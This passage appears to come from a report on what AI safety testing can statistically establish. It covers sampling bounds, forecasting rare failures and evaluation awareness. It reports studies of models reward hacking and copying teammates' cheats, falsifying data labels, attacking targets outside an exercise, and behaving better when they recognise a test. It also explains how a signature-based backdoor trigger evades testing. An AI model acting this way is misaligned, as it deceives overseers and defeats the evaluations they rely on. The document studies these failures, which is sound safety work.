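Testing each direction on its own, at one strength, may not predict what happens when directions occur together or more strongly. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives evidence from steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour. Hewitt trained two vectors that each worked for one task, but their sum steered the model towards an unrelated third task. A single vector also steered the model towards four different tasks at four different strengths.

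Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, and they may be unlike anything that ordinary text produces. Hewitt replies that nobody has a good definition of a "natural" direction, but accepts that some directions may behave simply. The experiments therefore don't show how often combinations have unexpected effects. A developer who wants to infer the model's behaviour from tests of single features would need evidence that such effects are rare.

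## What a clean sample of tests can establish statistically

A claim that a model rarely fails can rest on random sampling instead of a list of items to cover. If a developer tests the model on requests drawn at random from those that users send, the results support an upper limit on the failure rate for all such requests, even if nobody has sorted the requests into kinds or understands the model's internals.

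### The rule of three

If a model fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance that it passes *n* independent random tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 clean tests, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. Lowering the bound to one in a million requires about three million clean tests. The bound still holds if the model's answers vary randomly, as long as each test uses one answer to one randomly drawn request. If one of *n* tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

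The 95 per cent confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than 5 in 100 such samples would contain no failures. It does not mean that the model has a 95 per cent probability of meeting the bound, which would also depend on what else the developer knows. Even a failure rate of one in a million would mean about 1,000 failures in a billion conversations.

The tests also have to be independent, and Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that those in safety benchmarks usually are not. Benchmark writers produce many prompts from a few templates, so a model that handles one prompt in a family tends to handle the others. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average family size and ρ the correlation within a family. AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If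 they came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 274 independent prompts, and the bound after a clean run would rise from 0.57 to roughly 1.1 per cent.

Developers also need to state what they counted. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. So, as Kaur notes, nobody can work out the rate per response, which is the rate users experience.

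### One failure in a billion hours

Safety engineers ran into the limits of this approach long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the requirement that an airliner have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. They defend the number as reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure.

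In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so seeing a single failure would take about 1.14 million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

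Extrapolating from the improvement engineers see as they remove bugs may not shorten testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli tried this kind of extrapolation with data from six programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

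Littlewood and Strigini explain that finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns because testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so removing each one helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it has not is to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. This is a serious problem for language models because retraining a model to fix one failure can change its behaviour on unrelated requests, which makes clean tests of the old version weaker evidence about the new one.

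Language models are easier to test than flight software in one respect, because developers can run thousands of copies at once instead of waiting for real time to pass. If a test cost one cent, three million tests would cost $30,000 and three billion would cost $30 million. Judging the answers is harder. No team can read three million conversations carefully, so another model has to grade most of them. If that grader misses half of all failures at random, a clean report supports a bound of only 6/*n*. If it always misses one kind of failure, the report supports no bound on that kind.

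### Using prior evidence

A developer usually knows something about a system before testing it. Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with the test results, but the knowledge is hard to state without exaggeration. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that safety arguments need a formal treatment of confidence, because claims about reliability are rarely certain and will continue to depend on expert judgement.

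Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one statement from an expert, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most one in ten million". The analyst then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits the statement. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which no expert can honestly supply.

Suppose the target is 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million. In the least favourable case, the expert's 90 per cent sits at exactly one in ten million, and the other 10 per cent sits just above one in a million, where tests have the most trouble telling a bad system from a good one. After *n* clean tests, confidence in the target is at least

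θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ],

where θ is 0.9, ε is one in ten million and *p* is one in a million. This reaches 95 per cent after about 830,000 clean tests instead of three million. If the expert is only 80 per cent confident, it takes about 1.7 million. At 50 per cent it takes 3.3 million, so a weak opinion saves nothing.

An expert might reach 90 per cent confidence in a simple power station shutdown system by studying its design. It is much less clear what could justify such confidence in a general-purpose model before its release. The previous model's record is relevant, but the new model has different weights and often new abilities. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that, even for conventional software, combining several sources of evidence lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not enough to meet the most demanding targets.

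### What 520 clean prompts are worth

Kaur measures how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses: the model's harm rate is *p*, or it is half that. A clean run of *n* prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ.

The evidence in bits is −log₂ Λ, and each bit doubles the odds in favour of the lower rate. For 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the results are:

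| Higher harm rate | Evidence from 520 clean prompts | Shift in the odds | Clean prompts needed for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.78 bits | 13.7 times | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.375 bits | 1.3 times | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.038 bits | 1.03 times | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004 bits | 1.003 times | 460,514 |

A model that fails on 1 prompt in 100 would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a clean run would be surprising and informative. A model that fails on 1 in 100,000 has a 99.5 per cent chance of a clean run, and one that fails half as often has a 99.7 per cent chance, so a clean run is hardly any evidence for the lower rate over the higher one. The evidence for a failure rate of zero over 1 in 100,000 is only twice as strong.

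How much evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. Suppose both hypotheses start out equally likely, and releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. A clean result then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 prompts if the harm rate in question is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. The largest benchmark in Kaur's review had 2,100 prompts, so existing benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare ones.

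Kaur argues that at a harm rate of 1 in 100, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This is true when evidence is measured in bits, but with about five failures expected at the higher rate, a run with just one failure also favours the lower rate, a little less strongly than a clean run does. This does not help a developer making a "will not" claim.

### More discriminating tests

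The same formula works for any kind of test. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a test produces a harmful output from an unsafe model and *q*₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. Each clean test then provides

κ = |log₂[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]| bits,

and *n* independent tests provide *n*κ. Doubling the number of tests doubles the evidence, while a better test can raise κ more than a thousandfold.

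In one of Kaur's invented examples, a skilled team attacks a model for as long as its budget allows. Its campaigns succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. Matching this with a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 clean results if an unsafe model failed on 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000. But if the campaigns succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of acceptable ones, a failed campaign provides only 0.58 bits, because an attack that breaks almost every model does little to distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones.

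The whole campaign counts as one test, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because the attackers choose each prompt based on earlier answers. A second test requires a new campaign by a different team. To estimate *q*₁, a developer has to measure how often the campaign exposes the harmful capability in a model known to have it. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. The estimate will be too high if the real target recognises the test and behaves differently.

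A failed attack campaign is good evidence that a model lacks a weakness the attackers know how to find, but it does not provide a failure rate for ordinary use. In general, a clean result on one distribution of requests places no limit on failures under another, because the model could fail on every request of a kind that users often make but the tests almost never include. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user requests. On a scale where identical texts score 1, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to each other and 0.06 to the real requests. The real requests came mostly from ordinary use, so this difference does not show that the benchmarks are poor collections of attacks.

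### Estimating what the sample has not seen

Statisticians use the word "coverage" in another sense, for the share of future observations that will belong to kinds already in the sample. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a simple way to estimate the remainder. If *N*₁ kinds appear exactly once in a sample of *n*, the probability that the next observation belongs to an unseen kind is about

*N*₁ / *n*.

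Suppose a developer sorts a sample of 10,000 conversations into kinds, and 200 kinds appear only once. Each of those 200 conversations would have been of a new kind to a developer who had seen only the other 9,999. The sample therefore suggests that about 2 per cent of new conversations will be of a kind the developer has never seen, and that coverage in the statistician's sense is about 98 per cent.

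This figure weights each kind by how often it occurs, and it can be estimated without knowing how many kinds exist. It therefore offers a partial check on the completeness premise, which the other coverage measures leave to expert judgement. But, like other coverage figures, it depends on how finely the developer sorts conversations into kinds. If two conversations count as the same kind only when their wording is identical, nearly every conversation is unique and the unseen share approaches 100 per cent. If the developer sorts conversations into ten broad topics, the unseen share is probably zero.

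The computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied this estimate to fuzz testing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. Here a kind can be a path through the program. If a million random inputs have produced 20 paths that occurred only once, the next input has about a 20 in a million chance of taking a new path. If every undiscovered bug lies on an undiscovered path, the chance that the next input exposes a bug is no higher. This bound relies on the uniformity premise, because a known path may contain a bug that only certain values trigger. It also requires a fixed distribution of inputs, but many fuzzing tools change the distribution as they run in order to reach new paths.

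The 2 per cent in the conversation example is the estimated share of new conversations that will be of an unseen kind, not the share that will go badly. If the model handled all 10,000 conversations well, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.03 per cent on its failure rate, and most conversations of an unseen kind will probably go well too. The estimate matters more where a safety measure works only for listed kinds, such as a grading prompt written for one type of misbehaviour. A developer can also use the same method on failures. If reviewers find 12 kinds of misbehaviour in 10,000 conversations and three of them occur only once, about 3 in 10,000 new conversations will show a new kind.

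*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, applies a related calculation to real traffic. The researchers audited about 700,000 items from GPT-5.4's traffic after its release and found no new type of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would catch any new type that occurred at least ten times among those items, and that no more than ten new types existed. On those assumptions, they could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any new type that occurred in more than 0.00286 per cent of the traffic. This threshold is almost seven times as high as 3/*n*, because an auditor might need more than one example to recognise a type that nobody has described before.

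### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer can get more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given request produces a given harmful output. A request the model refuses nearly every time may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. If the output is a fixed sentence, researchers can calculate this directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the model to produce the sentence.

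The forecast uses the most dangerous requests in the sample. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only 1 request in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that for large *n*

−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *c* × *n*⁻ᵇ,

where *c* and *b* are constants that the researchers fit to the ten highest values. Suppose *Q* is 10⁻⁸ for 100 requests and 10⁻⁶ for 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with every tenfold increase, the worst of 100,000 requests should have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 2,400, and the worst of a million about 1 in 340.

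Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72 per cent were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors were very large, although only 34 per cent of the forecasts were too low.

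Unlike the rule of three, this method assumes that unseen failures continue the trend of the worst cases in the sample. If one rare kind of request behaves quite differently and the sample contains none, the fitted line will not reflect it. The experiments extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample and drew the small and large sets from the same source.

For most harms there is no single sentence to look for, so researchers have to sample many responses to the same request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 313 harmful requests. The model answered 1.6 per cent of them when it gave only its most likely response. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74 per cent of them.

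They reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to make an unsafe version, sample from that, and correct for the change:

estimate = average of *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*).

Here *h*(*x*) is 1 if response *x* is harmful and 0 otherwise, *p*(*x*) is its probability under the original model, and *q*(*x*) is its probability under the unsafe version. If half of the unsafe version's responses are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the original model's harm rate is 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples. The method needs access to the model's weights, and it will work badly if the unsafe version seldom fails in the same ways as the original model.

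Their results also show that a model's response to one request may be a poor guide to its response to similar ones. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's model Phi-4 had a harm probability of just under one in a million, but for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings it was 19 per cent. They could still predict the worst cases in a large set of rewordings from a random 30 per cent of it. This was a fairly easy test, because rewordings of the same original requests must have been in both the sample and the remainder.

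Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid the need for weights by approaching a rare event in stages. Suppose 10 per cent of random prompts produce an answer of more than 1,000 words. The researchers generate variations on those prompts and find that 10 per cent of them exceed 2,000 words, and so on. After four stages, they have reached an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 using far fewer than 10,000 tests. They measured runaway answers on 12 models, including GPT-5.4, with as few as 200 evaluations. However, their prompts are strings of word fragments that a mathematical procedure picks from another model's vocabulary. They state that the probabilities are for comparing models and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

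### Coverage items as strata

Lists of coverage items are also useful for sampling. A developer can sample inputs from each item separately and weight the results by how often each item comes up in real use, as in the example of dogs and cats. Statisticians call these groups of inputs strata, and the method doesn't require the model to behave the same way on every input in a stratum.

Suppose 1 per cent of requests concern dangerous chemistry, and the model fails on 1 per cent of those and on nothing else. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A simple random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about 100 on chemistry and would have a 37 per cent chance of finding no failures. If the developer instead takes 5,000 tests from chemistry and 5,000 from everything else, the chemistry tests should find about 50 failures. Weighting the results by each group's share of requests would then give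 an estimated overall failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 14 per cent of that figure.

Stratifying helps less when every test passes. With the 10,000 tests split equally, the bound for chemistry falls from about 3 per cent to 0.06 per cent, but the overall bound rises from 0.03 to about 0.06 per cent, because the developer has run only about half as many tests on the other 99 per cent of requests. To lower the overall bound as well, the developer would need evidence that failures are rare outside chemistry.

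The tests within each group have to be sampled at random. A covering array is not a random sample of what users do, so even if the model passes every test in one, the result cannot support an estimate of its failure rate, however many pairs of attribute values the array covers.

### When usage changes

All these bounds and estimates apply to the distribution the tests came from, and to deployment only if the operational profile stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment. They knew of no way to calculate reliability in one environment from measurements in another.

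Williams and colleagues had unusually good data for checking this, because OpenAI could compare its forecasts with what happened after release. Their forecasts were often close, but one was far too low. It concerned the model using a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and the real environment. Testing more conversations in the same simulation would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this error. Across all 20 types of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they did better for most types whose rates changed substantially.

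They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more over one model's lifetime than between successive models, though OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during that time. Their sample excluded business customers, programmers who connect to the model directly, and every conversation with an attached file, so the results support no bound on misbehaviour rates for any of these.

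A safety case can allow for changes in usage up to a stated limit. If no request becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the test distribution, the failure rate can be at most ten times as high. Three million clean tests would still support a bound of 1 in 100,000. This allowance fails if somebody finds a request that causes a failure and sends it repeatedly or shares it with others. It also fails for requests that could not have been in the sample, such as those that use a tool the previous model did not have.

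## When tested behaviour fails to carry over to similar cases

A model can fail on requests very similar to ones it has handled correctly, which violates the uniformity premise. It can also behave differently in deployment than under test, which violates the carry-over premise. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show both premises failing in general-purpose models, sometimes because of one sentence in the prompt.

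### The same request in other words

Kaur distinguishes between a model that refuses particular wordings of a harmful request and one that avoids the harm however the request is worded. A single test cannot show which kind a model is. Attackers have got past refusals by changing a request's tense or language, and Angell and colleagues found with Phi-4 that ordinary rewording can matter as much. Translation can affect harmless requests too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that output quality varies by language, so a pass in English is weak evidence about the same request in Swahili.

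A model's behaviour can also change with the wording of the surrounding instructions. In a test reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. The two sets of instructions differ in meaning, so a developer could reasonably treat them as separate coverage items. But if the item is "attacks on third parties", either version covers it, and the measured failure rate is 12 per cent or 0.4 per cent depending on which version the tester used.

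Earlier parts of a long conversation can also change a model's behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. In one experiment, each agent solved two problems in a single conversation. Seventy per cent of the agents that had seen a teammate cheat successfully during the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen no teammates' work. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Most of the effect therefore came from the earlier conversation, which is missing from tests that start with an empty conversation.

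Agents that keep memories between sessions have even longer histories. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an agent is a different test subject from one week to the next, even if nobody has updated it.

### Adversaries choose their inputs

The failure-rate bounds from random sampling do not hold against an adversary, who searches for requests that make the model fail. Even a low failure rate per attempt gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra withstood 99.79 per cent of prompt injections. At that rate, an attacker has a 19 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, and an 88 per cent chance in 1,000. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their chances may be better. The security company Gray Swan measured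 repeated attempts directly, using 1,810 attacks from its earlier competitions. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra in 8.5 per cent of cases, compared with 27.0 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

A coverage score does not reflect how many times a developer tried each item, because an item counts as covered after one attempt. A developer reports 100 per cent coverage whether they try each item once or 15 times.

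A fixed collection of attacks also becomes easier over time. For one of its tests, OpenAI had other models write prompts designed to defeat past GPT models, and it warns that the older models' low scores on them are therefore to be expected. By the same reasoning, a new model's high score is partly due to the fact that nobody designed the prompts to defeat it. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in training, which helps to show that Astra had not merely learned to resist one attacker's style. It also ran attackers that read Astra's answers and changed their approach over several turns. (Users face further safeguards, such as separate classifiers, which these tests left out.)

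### Triggers that testing cannot find

More testing would not always uncover these failures. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can hide a trigger that no efficient tester will find by querying the model. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly wants to sell approvals by telling customers how to change a few insignificant digits in their applications.

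The method uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, producing a valid signature is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many valid signatures on other messages. The trainer adds a signature check to the classifier, which then works as follows:

1. It treats one part of the input as a message and another part as a possible signature.
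2. If the signature is invalid, it gives the answer that the original classifier would give.
3. If the signature is valid, it gives the answer the trainer wants.

Suppose 1 in 2¹²⁸ possible signatures is valid. A tester who tried a billion random inputs every second for a billion years would have about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of hitting a valid one. Under the theorem, no efficient algorithm limited to queries can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. Both classifiers would therefore pass the same tests with the same coverage of topics, requirements or any other input-based items.

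The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but much of modern cryptography depends on it. The theorem also assumes a malicious trainer and a tester with limited computing time. It is about classifiers, although a similar check could probably be added to a model that writes text.

Access to the weights helps only partly. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise the signature check, so an auditor might notice it, perhaps as a group of neurons that no test activates. But the auditor still could not produce an input that triggers it, so the coverage gap would remain. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove, under further cryptographic assumptions, that for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, even someone with all the weights and training data cannot tell whether the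 network has a backdoor. They call this a proof of concept because practical networks usually go through further training that could disturb such a backdoor.

None of this shows that ordinary training produces such triggers. Anyone may find ordinary adversarial examples without a secret key, so a failed search by skilled attackers is still some evidence about an honestly trained model. To exclude a planted trigger, a safety case needs evidence about who trained the model and how. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that proving the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data is not enough unless the proof also covers the random numbers used in training.

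An attacker who can only add examples to the training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers triggers that enter a model only through the labels on such examples. If a model can learn the trigger rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails as well. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defence both succeeded when the secret rule was learnable, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. But the defender needs examples that set off the trigger, and a tester usually has none before release, so the result is probably most useful after an incident.

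### Tests that the model recognises

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, directly threatens the premise that tested behaviour carries over to similar cases. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked for statements of such awareness in models' written reasoning, and OpenAI published the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a different method, which Anthropic used. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the model's awareness to a concrete choice it made.

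| Model | Tests | Share with awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo, extra-high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo, extra-high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's audits, score of 6 or more | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's audits, score of 6 or more | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's audits, score of 6 or more | 36% |
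| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's audits, score of 6 or more | 43% |

The two sets of figures are not comparable, but within each set the newest model has the highest rate. Apollo's figures may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing it down, and OpenAI found that Astra controls the content of its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does.

Awareness matters for a safety case only if it changes behaviour, and there is less evidence about whether it does. In June 2026, Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects" for Claude Sonnet 5. cheema objects that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

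One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can now change its behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work tentative, and it used a single environment. The 34 per cent figure might underestimate cheating in real use, since the environment was artificial even without the line.

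Tests can also overstate the danger. In AISI's cybersecurity exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly recognised the simulation, the results make it look more dangerous than it is. But AISI notes that, in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they exceeded their instructions. A model that mistakes a real situation for a test may therefore behave worse than one that doesn't.

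If a developer excluded every test that the model recognised as a test, a recognition rate of 41 per cent would leave about 82 cells without a usable test in the earlier suite, which had one test in each of 200 cells. Coverage would fall from 100 to 59 per cent. The suite would probably lose much of its evidence about the most serious behaviour, because a staged opportunity for blackmail looks more like a test than a request to fix a spreadsheet does.

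Some evaluators have already declined to rely on such results. Anthropic said it withheld full results from three families of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had often recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But because of Astra's awareness of being tested and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

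### One agent and many

A developer might test an agent thoroughly on its own and then deploy it in a team, where it may behave differently. In Vaid's experiments, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams shared a record of the code each teammate had submitted, usually with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent then cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work.

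Even in the first round, when the record was still empty and there was no example to copy, 33 per cent of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record but without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

Rejecting the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. This suggests that agents were not only responding to approval but also copying a method that worked. Warnings from honest agents helped more when no label marked the cheat as accepted. With one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after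 two.

A small failure rate for single agents can become a large one for a team. If each of 16 agents has an independent 7 per cent chance of cheating, there is a 69 per cent chance that at least one will. If an automatic check accepts the cheating and the other agents see it, most of them may copy it.

Every agent in these comparisons received the same kind of task, so the uniformity premise fails if the coverage item is "a programming problem with a faulty test". A developer could split the item by what the record contains. Vaid varied the number of cheaters from zero to three, used four kinds of label (accepted, rejected, accepted but later reversed, and none), and added up to two warnings. This gives 13 possible states for a record: no cheats, or one to three cheats under one of the four labels. With zero, one or two warnings, there are 39 situations for every task, and a real team would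 see many more.

The results vary between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on one problem, compared with 2 per cent of the rest, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. All the experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, most used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how any particular team will behave, but they are a strong reason to test the whole team, including its shared records, before making a claim about it.

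### Repairing the premises

Adversarial search within each item can partly replace the uniformity premise. The developer looks for the worst input in the item instead of assuming that one pass represents all of it. The developer can then claim that attackers of a stated kind found no failure within a stated number of attempts. OpenAI reports some results in this form, counting Astra as successful at a budget of *n* attempts only if it withstands all *n*. Kaur recommends also reporting how consistently a model responds when testers transform the same prompt, and how well it resists held-out families of attack. This would at least measure the sensitivity to wording that a single test misses. Adversarial search does not ensure that tested behaviour carries over, because a model may recognise an attack as a test, and it cannot find the triggers that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

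Tested behaviour carries over better when the tests are drawn from real usage. OpenAI collected 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use of its models. For each, it kept the earlier conversation and had Astra write the next turn, while another model simulated any tool responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of cases, far below Apollo's figures but well above the 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated awareness does not explain its advantage.

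Other models may have written the earlier turns in these tests, so the results cannot show what would have happened if Astra had written them itself. OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside users send different requests. Sampling ordinary work also reveals little about what an adversary could find.

When test results don't carry over from one version of a model to the next, the developer can fix this by repeating the tests after each update. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but that it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Results from an older model would have overstated the first problem and understated the second. The developer also has to measure evaluation awareness again. In peralice's experiment, mentioning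 a benchmark made little difference to Fable 5.1, but a developer who assumed the same of Fable 5.2 would have been badly wrong.

Events other than a model update should also prompt new tests. Richard and colleagues propose defining the conditions under which evidence expires and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For an agent that stores memories or chooses its own tools, evidence might sensibly expire when the agent adds a new tool or accumulates a certain amount of memory, even if the model's weights have not changed.

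## Coverage in published safety cases for frontier models

A safety case can depend on coverage without giving a coverage percentage. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a case that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The case relies heavily on inferring that the model lacks these abilities because it failed the researchers' tasks, which assumes that the tasks cover the abilities.

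### From failed tasks to inability

The top-level claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". (The paper's abstract has the softer "almost certainly incapable".) The claim concerns use inside the company. As *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* sets it out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about its deployment and being able to use them, and stealth on a par with the most skilled humans.
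2. Proxy tasks, which are artificial stand-ins for parts of real scheming, test for these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tasks and does worse than people on the stealth tasks.
4. It therefore lacks at least one of the abilities and cannot cause severe harm.

DeepMind bases this high stealth requirement on an analogy with employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. If severe harm requires both abilities, DeepMind only has to show that the model lacks one of them.

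Like any inability argument, this inference needs a uniformity premise. It also needs a completeness premise, which is that the tasks must represent every relevant form of the ability.

### Eleven tests or three

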